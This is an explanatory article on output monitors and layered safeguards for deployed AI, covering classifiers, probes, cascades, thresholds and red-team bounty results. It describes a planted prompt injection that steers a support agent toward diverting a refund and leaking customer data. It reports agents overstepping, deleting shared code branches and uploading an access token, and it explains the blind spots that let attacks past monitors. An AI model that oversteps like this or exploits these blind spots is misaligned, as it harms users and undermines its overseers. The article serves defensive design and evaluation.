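# Model-based output monitors as a layer of defence in deployed AI: the case for and against

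## What is an output monitor, and where does it sit among the other layers?

An output monitor is a second AI model, or a small classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories), that reads what a deployed AI system writes or is about to do and decides whether to let it through. The monitored model is the system whose output the monitor reads. Companies use monitors to check the answers of chat assistants and the actions of AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them send email, run commands or move money. Some monitors are tiny and return little more than a score. Others, called oversight models, are language models that judge a whole conversation or record of actions.

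Developers seldom use a monitor alone. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with several safeguards, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that none of them is a perfect defence by itself. The company trains the model to decline dangerous requests, uses classifiers to check the conversation as it happens, and later looks for patterns of misuse. Each such safeguard is a layer, and defence in depth means using several layers so that harm occurs only if all of them fail on the same occasion.

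### Four sources of harm

The most familiar source of harm is a user who wants help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack or a pathogen. Such a user may try a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to give answers its safeguards should prevent.

In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent reads and may follow.

An agent can do harm through an honest mistake, without any hostile party. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the monitor inside the company's programming agent, divides these mistakes into two kinds. In the first, the agent misjudges how far an action reaches and mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. In the second, it understands the task but oversteps, using a password it found or deleting something that was in the way. Anthropic's internal log of incidents includes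 an agent that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches (lines of work on a shared code store), and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Overstepping is hard to catch because it looks like ordinary problem-solving taken a little too far.

The last source is a model that pursues its own aims. Anthropic wrote in the same article that it was not seeing this in practice at the time, though it evaluates every model for such behaviour before release.

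Anthropic argues that the remedy is to block the action, whatever the cause. That is right, but the evidence of trouble is in a different place for each cause. With a malicious user it is in the request, with an injection it is in a document, and with an honest mistake it is in the difference between what the person asked for and what the agent did. Anthropic tuned its monitor mainly to overstepping and mistakes, the cases for which it had real examples, so a good result on those is only weak evidence of how well the monitor handles other causes, such as malicious users and injections.

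### From reactors to cheese

Nuclear engineers took up defence in depth in the 1960s and early 1970s, as Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud recount in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (2017). The starting point was a set of physical barriers between radioactive material and the outside world. Barriers alone did not give enough assurance, according to IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, because the barriers themselves needed protection. Engineers therefore arranged equipment and procedures in levels, three at first and later five:

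1. conservative design and good construction, to prevent faults;
2. control systems and surveillance, to detect and correct abnormal operation;
3. safety systems for the accidents that the designers foresaw;
4. measures to limit a severe accident once it has begun;
5. emergency response outside the plant.

Each level comes into play when the one before it fails. The agency sets two conditions that also apply to software. First, the levels should be independent, so that the failure of one does not cause the next to fail. Fire, flood and earthquake can disable several levels at once, so designers physically separate redundant equipment. Second, having the other levels does not justify running a plant with one missing. A later IAEA presentation makes independence part of the definition, which refers to "consecutive and independent levels of protection" that would all have to fail before anyone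 was harmed.

The best-known picture of the idea comes from the psychologist James Reason. In *Human error* (2000), he compared defences to slices of Swiss cheese, except that the holes are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location". A hole in one slice normally does no damage, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. Reason traced the holes to two causes. Active failures are slips and violations by the people at the controls, such as the Chernobyl operators who switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions result from older decisions by designers and managers and can lie dormant for years; Reason's examples include untrustworthy alarms and unworkable procedures. The picture took about ten years to reach its familiar form, and John Wreathall directly influenced it (Larouzee and Le Coze, *Good and bad reasons*, 2020).

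The holes in different layers are often not independent, though the picture suggests they are, and this matters a good deal for AI. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US health-research agency AHRQ, gives the example of emergency surgery. Three checks should stop a surgeon from operating on the wrong side of the body: the labels on the X-ray, a meeting with the patient beforehand, and a mark on the skin. In an emergency, the same hurry can make all three fail.

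*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) points out that the model draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action", but an attacker does not wait for holes to line up by chance. Protection against intruders at nuclear sites already departs from the reactor model for a related reason. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* argues that the barriers there are not independent, because they all serve to detect or delay an intruder until a response arrives.

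In the Swiss cheese model, an output monitor is an added slice. Perneger surveyed 85 health-care professionals who said they were familiar with the model. When asked how to make a system safer in its terms, 89% chose plugging a hole and only 32% chose adding a slice, although both answers fit the model.

### One message through the whole stack

In an invented example, a furniture shop uses an AI agent to handle its support inbox. The agent can look up orders, send email and issue refunds. It opens a complaint about a late delivery, which is followed by instructions for the agent to refund the order to a different account and send another customer's order history to an outside address.

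An input check reads the raw message, including the planted passage, before the agent does and looks for signs of an attempt to hijack the agent. Because it has no information about what the agent will do next, it may struggle to distinguish an instruction aimed at the agent from a suspicious email that a worried customer has pasted in to ask whether it is genuine. The shop can have the check reject the message or pass it on with a warning. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a scanner reads files, web pages and other material and, if something looks wrong, warns the agent to treat it as suspect and return to the user's request. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for agent developers, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain. If the shop's front-desk agent hands the case to a refund agent, the check does not run on whatever the refund agent goes on to read.

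If the input check finds nothing, the next layer is the monitored model's own refusal. The agent has more information than the input check had, because it sees the shop's instructions, the complaint and the order record. It should ignore the planted passage, answer the customer and perhaps alert the staff. But the same model both reads the planted text and judges it, so if it accepts the planted instruction, it won't refuse, and nothing in this layer will raise an alarm.

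The agent complies and prepares a refund and an email. Ordinary software then checks each against the shop's permission rules. It receives only the tool's name and details (amount, account, recipient), not the conversation. A rule that refunds may go only to the original card stops the diverted refund, whatever led the agent to attempt it. No comparable rule stops the email, because writing to outside addresses is the agent's job. A rule can allow an action, forbid it or send it to a person. Claude Code applies its rules before the monitor, as Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains, and a rule that forbids an action applies in every mode. Such a rule is a hard limit, a control that does not depend on a model's judgment.

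The email reaches the output monitor as a draft. The monitor has the recipient, the text, the shop's instructions and, depending on the design, some or all of the conversation. It can detect that the email gives details of one customer's purchases to a stranger, a problem the shop would find very hard to define in a rule, and it can then hold the email back. It cannot determine for certain why the agent wrote the email. Designers also face a tradeoff in how much to let the monitor read. Anthropic removes the agent's own commentary, so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into a bad decision, and the results of tools, so that planted text does not reach the monitor. As a result, the monitor sometimes cannot tell whether the agent took a detail from a real record or made it up.

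Choosing whether to show the monitor the user's request is harder for the furniture shop than for a programmer. The programmer's request and the hostile text arrive separately, but a customer's message to a support inbox can contain both. A monitor that reads the message can also be manipulated by the hostile text, but it needs the message to check whether the customer asked for a refund.

A monitor also checks only what the operator routes through it. In OpenAI's toolkit, output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer, while tool checks run before and after every call to the tools they are attached to. A shop that checked only the final reply to the customer would miss the email to the stranger. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect.

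If the monitor passes the email, it goes out, and the only remaining layer is a review of the log. The reviewer, whether a person or a model, can read the original message alongside the agent's steps, the other layers' verdicts and several hundred other cases. This can reveal a pattern, such as nine emails in a week to the same unfamiliar address, even if each email looks ordinary on its own. The reviewer can't recall the email, but the shop can warn the customer whose data leaked and tighten a rule before more emails go out.

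### Before release or after, and what happens then

Some monitors hold back an answer or action until they have checked it, which makes the user wait. Others review it after release, which causes no delay but is too late to stop it.

Chat assistants that send their answers piece by piece allow something in between. *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, from Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, describes two modes. In the default mode, the system holds back each piece of text until it has been checked. In the other, the system sends text to the reader immediately, checks it in the background, and cuts off the rest if it finds a problem. Some of the unwanted text may already be on the screen by then. That may do little damage in a chat, but an action such as a refund can't be stopped partway, so the faster mode gives up most of the protection for actions.

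An operator can respond to a flagged output in several ways. The simplest is to block it, which need not end the task. Claude Code returns a blocked action to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. OpenAI's guardrails library has a similar default. If a customer-support agent's tool call fails the check, for example, the agent can carry on and explain the problem to the customer.

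A milder response is to let the output through with a warning. Claude Code does this when an agent has delegated work to a second agent and the monitor flags the result. The first agent still receives the report, with a security notice above it.

A newer response is to hand the request to a weaker model. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers) to a less capable model. This gives dangerous users less help while still answering harmless ones. Anthropic intends users to be able to see the switch, and it refuses some requests outright, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

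The operator can also ask a human to approve an action. In OpenAI's example, an agent tries to cancel an order. The run stops, the software saves its state, and work resumes when somebody approves or rejects the cancellation. The value of this check depends on whether the person reads the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts they get. Most of those prompts are probably for routine commands, but Anthropic takes the figure as a sign that many people approve by reflex.

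Finally, a monitor can record what it detects without acting on it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a mode that does this, which lets an operator test a monitor before allowing it to block anything. Bedrock Guardrails can also mask personal details, replacing a name with a tag and letting the rest of the text through.

### When the monitor gives no verdict

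Like any other software, a monitor can fail, for example when a request times out or a reply comes back in a form that the rest of the system cannot read. The system can then either let the action go ahead unchecked (failing open) or refuse it (failing closed).

OpenAI advises developers of cybersecurity agents to fail closed if review times out or becomes unavailable. Claude Code likewise denies an action if the server returns no verdict, and can stop the agent's turn after ten such responses in a row. But if the monitor is unavailable when a delegated agent finishes its work, Claude Code still delivers that agent's report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. This is probably because a report is only text and most of what the main agent does with it will be checked separately, whereas a command may be irreversible once it runs.

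If the furniture shop's monitor fails closed, an outage on a busy Saturday stops every email, including thousands that were fine. Failing open keeps the shop running with a layer missing, possibly without anyone noticing, and benefits anyone who can cause an outage. The nuclear rule about missing levels supports failing closed, but a business with customers waiting will be tempted to fail open.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

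Even a monitor in perfect working order makes errors of two kinds. Its miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it lets through:

miss rate = harmful cases missed ÷ all harmful cases

Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it stops:

false-alarm rate = harmless cases stopped ÷ all harmless cases

Engineers also call these the false-negative and false-positive rates. Many monitors give each case a score, and the system blocks any case that scores at or above a threshold the operator picks. The table uses invented counts for the shop, where 50 of 10,050 actions are harmful and the monitor gives each action a suspicion score from 0 to 100.

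| Threshold | Harmful, stopped | Harmful, missed | Harmless, stopped | Harmless, passed | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 47 | 3 | 850 | 9,150 | 6% | 8.5% |
| 50 | 44 | 6 | 200 | 9,800 | 12% | 2% |
| 80 | 41 | 9 | 40 | 9,960 | 18% | 0.4% |

The monitor is the same in every row. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 20 stops six more harmful actions and 810 more harmless ones, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the six would have done.

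Anthropic faced much the same trade-off between false alarms and misses, with real data, when it built the Claude Code monitor. A first stage that uses little compute screens every case that reaches it and passes only the suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more. The first stage answers yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. On its own, it stopped 8.5% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, which Anthropic counts as false alarms, and missed 6.6% of a separate set of actions in which the agent had overstepped. When the second stage was added to reason at length about each flagged action, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. A second stage of this kind cannot increase false alarms or reduce misses, because it can release actions the first stage flagged but cannot catch those it let through.

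Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it comes from only 52 oversteps, so with sampling error the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it.

Changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, but operators can also improve the classifier, which can reduce one kind without an equal increase in the other. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it admitted that it had deliberately tuned the safeguards to be cautious and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company later rewrote its definition of permitted content with outside experts and retrained the biology classifier. The new version triggers on far fewer harmless requests and, by Anthropic's checks,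 still generally triggers on harmful ones.

### Less risk, or the same risk elsewhere?

The case for adding a monitor is that even a fairly mediocre one can be worth having, provided it fails on different occasions from the other layers. Suppose the shop's other layers let ten harmful emails a year reach the outbox. A monitor with a 17% miss rate would miss about two of them. Those two are joint misses, harmful cases that two or more layers all let through. Anthropic makes the same argument for its own monitor, which it says "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable".

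Sceptics doubt that the monitor fails independently of the other layers. The ten emails that reach the outbox have already got past those layers, and whatever got them through may get them past the monitor too. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that ten layers that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, and one time in ten if their failures coincide perfectly. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers on the security of agents and blame weak isolation for letting a weakness in one part of an agent spread to others.

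Another objection is that the arithmetic holds only if everything else stays the same, and a shop that trusts its monitor may raise the refund limit, let the agent into more customer records, or stop having staff read the outgoing mail. In Claude Code, the monitor replaced a layer, since it approves actions that a person used to approve. Anthropic considers the monitor a substantial improvement over running the agent with no checks, but "arguably a regression" compared with a user who reviews every action carefully. It responds that few users review carefully.

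Both sides can accept every figure in the table above and still disagree, because a miss rate describes only the monitor. They dispute whether less harm gets past all the layers combined than before, once the monitor is in place and people have adjusted to it.

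## How does a monitor decide what to stop?

Monitors decide what to stop in three main ways. A general language model can apply a written policy to each case. A smaller model can learn from labelled examples to distinguish harmful content from harmless content. A probe, a very small classifier, can classify the monitored model's internal state instead of its words. The big AI companies now combine these methods, which differ most in how easily an operator can change the rules and how much computing each decision takes.

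### A model that reads the policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a pair of models built for the first design. Each model receives a policy and a piece of content, and returns a decision with its reasoning. Developers write the policy, which need not be about danger. For example, a gaming forum could use either model to find posts about cheating. Because the model reads the policy every time, a developer can reword a rule and have it apply to the next message. The reasoning also helps the developer see where a rule was unclear.

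Rewording a monitor's instructions doesn't always help, though. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested eight alternatives to its original instructions asking Google's Gemini models to pick out requests for help with cyberattacks. None of them produced a significant improvement.

OpenAI names two weaknesses of its reasoning models. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform them on complex risks, and reasoning about every message is slow and takes a lot of compute. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total compute. To reduce this in areas such as biology and self-harm, the company uses a small, fast classifier to select the relevant messages and sends only those to the reasoning model.

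### A model trained on examples

A trained classifier learns from examples and is not given the policy itself. People or other models label thousands of examples according to the policy, and training adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels. The classifier runs quickly and uses little compute, but when the policy changes, somebody has to produce new examples and train it again.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), make the training examples easier to produce. Staff write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules for what the model may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. Anthropic then generates artificial training examples from these rules, so the written policy affects the classifier only indirectly, through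 training. Changing the policy is still slow, and Anthropic took several weeks to revise Fable 5's biology rules.

### A probe inside the monitored model

As a language model writes, it converts each token (a word or part of a word) into long lists of numbers called activations. It repeats this in a series of steps called network layers, which are unrelated to layers of defence. The model uses the activations to choose its next token, and a probe reuses them for monitoring.

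Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the second generation of Anthropic's system, which relies on the simplest kind of probe, a linear one. Its estimate at token t that the exchange is harmful is

p(t) = σ(W·ψ(t) + b)

Here ψ(t) is the list of activations at that token from all the network's layers, joined end to end. W is a list of weights, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, b. The total is called a logit, written z(t), and can be any number. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the logit into a probability between 0 and 1, so a logit of zero becomes 0.5. Training finds the W and b that give the best predictions.

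Running the probe takes very little computation, because the monitored model has already produced the activations. For a model with 46 network layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about eight billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

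The drawback of a probe is that it requires access to the model's internals. A shop that rents its agent from an AI company cannot build one, and a probe fitted to one model's activations generally won't work on another's. Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, but for the system that guards Sonnet 4.5 they used activations from Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that probes are also harder to fool, since attackers can more easily influence what a model writes than how it represents a request internally. That may be true of casual attackers, but Kramár and colleagues, whose work led Google to put probes into Gemini, concluded that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Their probes read only the user's request, though, while Anthropic's also read the model's answer.

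### Judging an answer before it is finished

Chat assistants send their answers as they write them, so a monitor has to keep deciding whether to let the next piece through. This makes training harder, because the labels apply to whole exchanges (a user's message and the model's answer) and don't mark the token at which an exchange turns harmful. Cunningham and colleagues changed the basic probe in two ways to deal with this.

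The first is smoothing. A single word in a harmless answer about poisons might push the score up for a moment, and one flag is enough to cut the answer off. During training, the probe therefore uses the average logit over the latest M tokens:

z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−M+1)] / M

M, the number of tokens averaged together, is 16. If fifteen tokens each score −2 and one scores 8, the average is about −1.4, so the single high score does not make the passage look harmful. Sixteen tokens that each score 1 have a higher average, 1. Much longer windows made the probe worse, presumably because they also average out short harmful passages. In deployment, the probe keeps a running average that gives older tokens less and less weight, which requires storing one number instead of the last sixteen.

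The second change is to the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. Two exchanges might begin with the same paragraph on the history of pesticides, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. If every token counts equally, the dangerous exchange pulls the scores for that paragraph up and the other pulls them down, so the probe ends up at a probability of 0.5 for a harmless paragraph.

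The softmax-weighted loss avoids this by giving most of the weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

L = Σ w(t) · ℓ(y, σ(z̄(t))), where w(t) = e^(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ e^(z̄(s)/τ)

Here y is the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and ℓ is binary cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a wrong prediction. The sum in the weight runs over all scored positions s in the exchange, so the weights add to one. The setting τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on high scores; the researchers used 1.

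In an invented exchange with smoothed logits of −4, −3, 0 and 4 at four points, the weights are roughly 0.03%, 0.1%, 1.8% and 98%. If the exchange is harmful, the low scores at the start add almost nothing to the probe's penalty. If it is harmless, the high score at the end makes up nearly the whole penalty, which is appropriate because in use that score alone would have blocked the rest of the answer. Compared with probes the researchers trained without these changes, each change on its own let fewer jailbreaks through, and the two together worked best.

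Very long inputs raise a similar problem. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe that averages over an entire prompt misses nearly all attacks buried in hundreds of thousands of tokens of computer code, because the harmless tokens far outnumber the harmful ones. Taking the highest score tends to cause false alarms, because a long prompt has many chances to produce a stray high score. The probe they selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Training a probe directly on long prompts worked well but was 22 times as expensive.

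### Reading the answer together with the question

Anthropic's first system, from 2025, had two classifiers. One read the user's prompt, and the other read the model's answer as it appeared, without the prompt. Each could be wrong because it had only half of the conversation. For example, "Heat it gently for forty minutes" might refer to soup or to something toxic, and the answer alone doesn't show which. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the system further, attackers got through by exploiting this weakness.

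The researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt first and then reads the answer in batches of tokens, each time along with the whole conversation so far. Storing the computation already done on the earlier text keeps the amount of computation manageable. The exchange classifier needed no special training, and the team used its existing input classifier. In red-teaming, where people are paid to attack a system to measure its weaknesses, the rate of serious successful attacks fell by more than half.

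Compute use rose by 50% because a larger model, built on Claude Haiku 3.5, replaced the small output classifier and had to read every answer as well as every prompt.

### How the probe and the classifier share the work

To reduce compute, the team used a cascade, with a lighter stage followed by a heavier one, as Claude Code does. In the first version, both stages were language models, the first about a third of the size of the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. This version used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The second-stage model was newer and better optimised, which would have cut compute threefold by itself, so the cascade accounted for a further factor of just under two. The first stage still had to read everything and accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute.

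In the final version, a probe does the screening. It follows every exchange as the model writes, and when its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent on about 5.5% of exchanges. For those, the system combines the two logits:

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

The second classifier therefore can't simply overrule the probe. If it returns −3, a fairly confident "harmless", the combined score is −0.25 when the probe's logit is 2, but 0.85 when the probe's logit is 4. The designers kept the probe's score in the combined score because the two classifiers tend to err on somewhat different cases. Of every 10,000 exchanges, about 550 went to the second stage, and the system marked about five for refusal.

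The next table gives the computing cost of each version, with the 2025 design set at 100.

| System | How it reads the conversation | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Prompt and answer apart | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Answer together with prompt | 150 |
| Cascade of two language models | Small model reads everything, larger one reads about 10% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | Probe reads everything, classifier reads about 5.5% | 3.5 |

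The last reduction in cost can be reconstructed from two changes. Removing the screening model, which accounts for 77% of the 27.8, leaves 6.4. Sending 5.5% of traffic to the second stage instead of 10% lowers that to 3.5. Nearly all the remaining cost comes from checking the few exchanges that the probe flags.

Anthropic puts the cost of the original system at 23.7% of the cost of running the monitored model, and the cost of the new one at roughly 1%. The second figure is for traffic to Claude Opus 4, and the same monitor would add proportionally more to the cost of running a cheaper model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had rolled out the upgraded system earlier that year.

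The first stage of OpenAI's cascade for biology checks whether the topic is biology, whereas Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak attempt. Identifying a topic is easier, but the filter must pass on every innocent biology question along with the dangerous ones, so the expensive second stage probably has more to check.

### Which actions get checked

A monitor that checks actions judges whole commands rather than half-finished sentences, because a command either runs or doesn't. It has to assess what the command would do and whether the user agreed to it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a monitor approves actions in place of the user, uses a general language model with a written policy for this. The model was originally Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Sonnet 5.

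The monitor would be slow and expensive if it judged everything, so Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files, run without a check, as does anything the user's own rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, since the programmer can review and undo them with version control.
3. Everything else goes to the monitor, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

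The first tier could let dangerous commands through because many users had written rules so broad that they allowed almost any command. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. Auto mode suspends these broad rules because they would otherwise keep the most dangerous commands from reaching the monitor. Narrow rules stay in force, but even they can let a destructive command through if it starts with words the rule allows. Users who worry about this can send nearly all shell commands to the monitor, which adds a short wait each time.

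OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, leaves more of the sorting of actions to a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by ordinary software. The agent can act freely inside the sandbox but must ask before doing anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The monitor reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. The weakness is that the monitor cannot catch harm done inside the sandbox.

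Trębacz and colleagues argue that a separate model should judge the agent's requests, because developers train the agent to finish tasks, which creates pressure to treat a permission check as another obstacle. A separate model only has to decide whether to grant permission. Its decisions are also easier to measure and improve when they are not mixed with the agent's other work.

### What the written policy contains

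The policy for Claude Code's monitor is mostly fixed text, with space for users to add their own rules in prose. Anthropic advises users to describe their systems as they would to a new engineer. One part lists the places the monitor may trust, such as servers and code repositories owned by the user's company. By default, the monitor trusts only the current project and the remote copies already linked to it.

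The monitor then works through the rules in order of strength. Some blocks are absolute, such as the one against sending private data to outsiders. A listed exception or a clear request from the user overrides the others. A request counts only if it describes the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but "clean up the repo" does not.

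Anthropic also instructs the monitor to evaluate commands by what they would do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the monitor evaluates the script's contents. It treats a chain of commands as one action. A dangerous step should therefore count as dangerous even when the script or chain containing it looks harmless.

### Why a second stage can only release

In auto mode's cascade, the same model runs both stages. It reads the policy and the session record, gives a quick yes or no, and reviews the same material again only if it flagged the action. Only the last line of its instructions changes for the second pass, so the system can reuse nearly all the computation from the first.

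The second stage sees only what the first has flagged, and two short formulas show what follows from that. Let m be the first stage's miss rate and r the share of correctly flagged harmful actions that the second stage then releases by mistake. Let f be the first stage's false-alarm rate and u the share of wrongly flagged harmless actions that the second stage goes on blocking. For the whole cascade:

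miss rate = m + (1 − m) × r

false-alarm rate = f × u

Because r is at least zero and u is at most one, the miss rate cannot fall below m and the false-alarm rate cannot rise above f. In Anthropic's measurements, u was about 5% (0.4 ÷ 8.5) and r was about 11% ((17 − 6.6) ÷ (100 − 6.6)). The second stage corrected about 19 in 20 of the false alarms it received, but it also let through about one in nine of the harmful actions that the first stage had caught.

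The cascade may miss more than its first stage would alone, but the first stage was never a realistic monitor by itself. It stopped one harmless action in twelve, which few programmers would tolerate. To be usable alone, it would have to flag far fewer actions, and it would then miss more harmful ones. When a second stage checks those flags, a false alarm uses only a little computing and causes a short delay, so the designers can set the first stage to flag much more. A cascade may well miss less than a single monitor that users would tolerate. The same reasoning explains why Anthropic's probe can send on 5.5% of chat traffic for further checking when the system refuses only a tiny part of it.

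Kramár and colleagues instead give their probe two thresholds. The system allows anything that scores below the lower one, blocks anything above the upper one, and sends only the cases in between to a language model. The language model can catch harmful requests that a single cut-off in that middle range would have allowed, and release harmless ones that it would have blocked. This avoids running the language model on obvious attacks, but leaves the probe's errors outside the middle range uncorrected. In their tests, such a cascade cost about a fiftieth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and made slightly fewer errors, though the margins of error overlap.

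Whether a monitor makes "fewer errors" depends on how much weight each kind of error gets. When the researchers set their thresholds, they gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because real attacks are rare and they wanted the monitor to almost never block an ordinary user. Someone more worried about attacks would give missed attacks more weight and get a different monitor from the same components.

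### What the monitor may see

Claude Code's monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the exact commands the agent wants to run. It does not read the agent's commentary, because that may contain excuses such as "the user implicitly approved it earlier", or tool results, because those can contain planted instructions.

In Anthropic's tests of the alternatives, a monitor that read everything did worse on real cases of overstepping, perhaps because a shorter record is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. A monitor that read only the tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions, but without the user's messages, it also blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

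Outside research partly supports this choice. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* reports that monitors often do better when they read less of an agent's reasoning and actions. One apparent cause was that agents mentioned their harmful side task so openly that the monitor mistook it for part of the assignment. But monitors that read none of the reasoning never performed best in those experiments. The best monitors usually judged a few selected excerpts, which suggests that Anthropic may be discarding some useful evidence along with the misleading evidence.

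The choice also means the monitor cannot catch an agent whose commands look harmless but whose reasoning shows they are not. Anthropic regards monitoring the agent's reasoning as a separate, complementary check. The present design has an advantage when an agent conceals its motives, because the monitor can still stop the agent if the command itself breaks a rule.

Because the monitor does not see tool results, it cannot always tell whether the agent looked something up or guessed it, as when the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 4471. A similar problem arises when a command deletes the folder a variable refers to and nothing the monitor can read gives the variable's value. Claude Code blocks such a command until the agent writes out the full path or the user names it.

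According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex monitor, by contrast, typically reads tool outputs, along with the agent's visible updates to the user but not its hidden reasoning. It can also occasionally look things up for itself. Such a monitor can check whether job 4471 belongs to the user, but it is also exposed to any hostile text in the tool outputs. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that red-teaming found ways to mislead it into approving commands, though they do not say that tool outputs were to blame.

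Anthropic has since strengthened its monitor, after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got through. It did this mainly by giving the monitor back some context, including whether a code repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work. Claude Code itself checks for unsaved work just before running a command that could destroy it. The monitor therefore gets this information from ordinary software and doesn't have to rely on the agent's claims or on a web page that a stranger may have written.

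A monitor can also miss unauthorised actions when one agent hands work to another. The first agent's instructions look like user messages to a monitor watching the second agent, so everything in them seems authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the assignment before handing it over, while the user's actual request is still visible.

In a long session, the monitor can lose access even to the user's instructions. If a programmer says "don't push anything until I've reviewed it", the monitor treats this as a reason to block a push. But it rereads the instruction from the session record at each check, and Claude Code shortens that record when the session grows too long, so the instruction may be lost. Anthropic tells users who need a guarantee to write a rule that forbids the action outright.

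## How much do monitors stop when they are tested?

Testers can pay people to attack a monitor and record how much work a successful attack takes, or they can run the monitor on a prepared set of harmful cases and count the misses. Anthropic has relied mainly on the first method for its chat classifiers and on the second for Claude Code's auto mode. Independent researchers have since tested both products, and the monitors mostly did worse than in Anthropic's own tests.

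### Bounties for breaking the chat classifiers

Anthropic reported that the first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Cunningham and colleagues later compared their own implementation of that design, which has separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer, with the three designs that followed it.

In each system's bounty programme, participants looked for a single way of prompting that would make the monitored model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000 across campaigns. A language model graded each answer against a checklist of key facts taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's, and an attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it produced such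 answers to at least six of the questions.

| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts (95% range) | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 (1.0–3.2) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 (0.1–3.2) | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 (0.3–2.1) | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 (0.01–2.8) | 0.050% |

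The ranges are standard 95% intervals for counts of this size, and all four overlap. If the newest system were as weak as the cascade, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and one or none nearly half the time. Finding only one is therefore weak evidence that the newest system is stronger. The evidence that the newer designs as a group beat the oldest is somewhat better. Testers found 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on the newer designs and 13 in 695,000 on the oldest, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in the newer designs' favour about one time in twenty.

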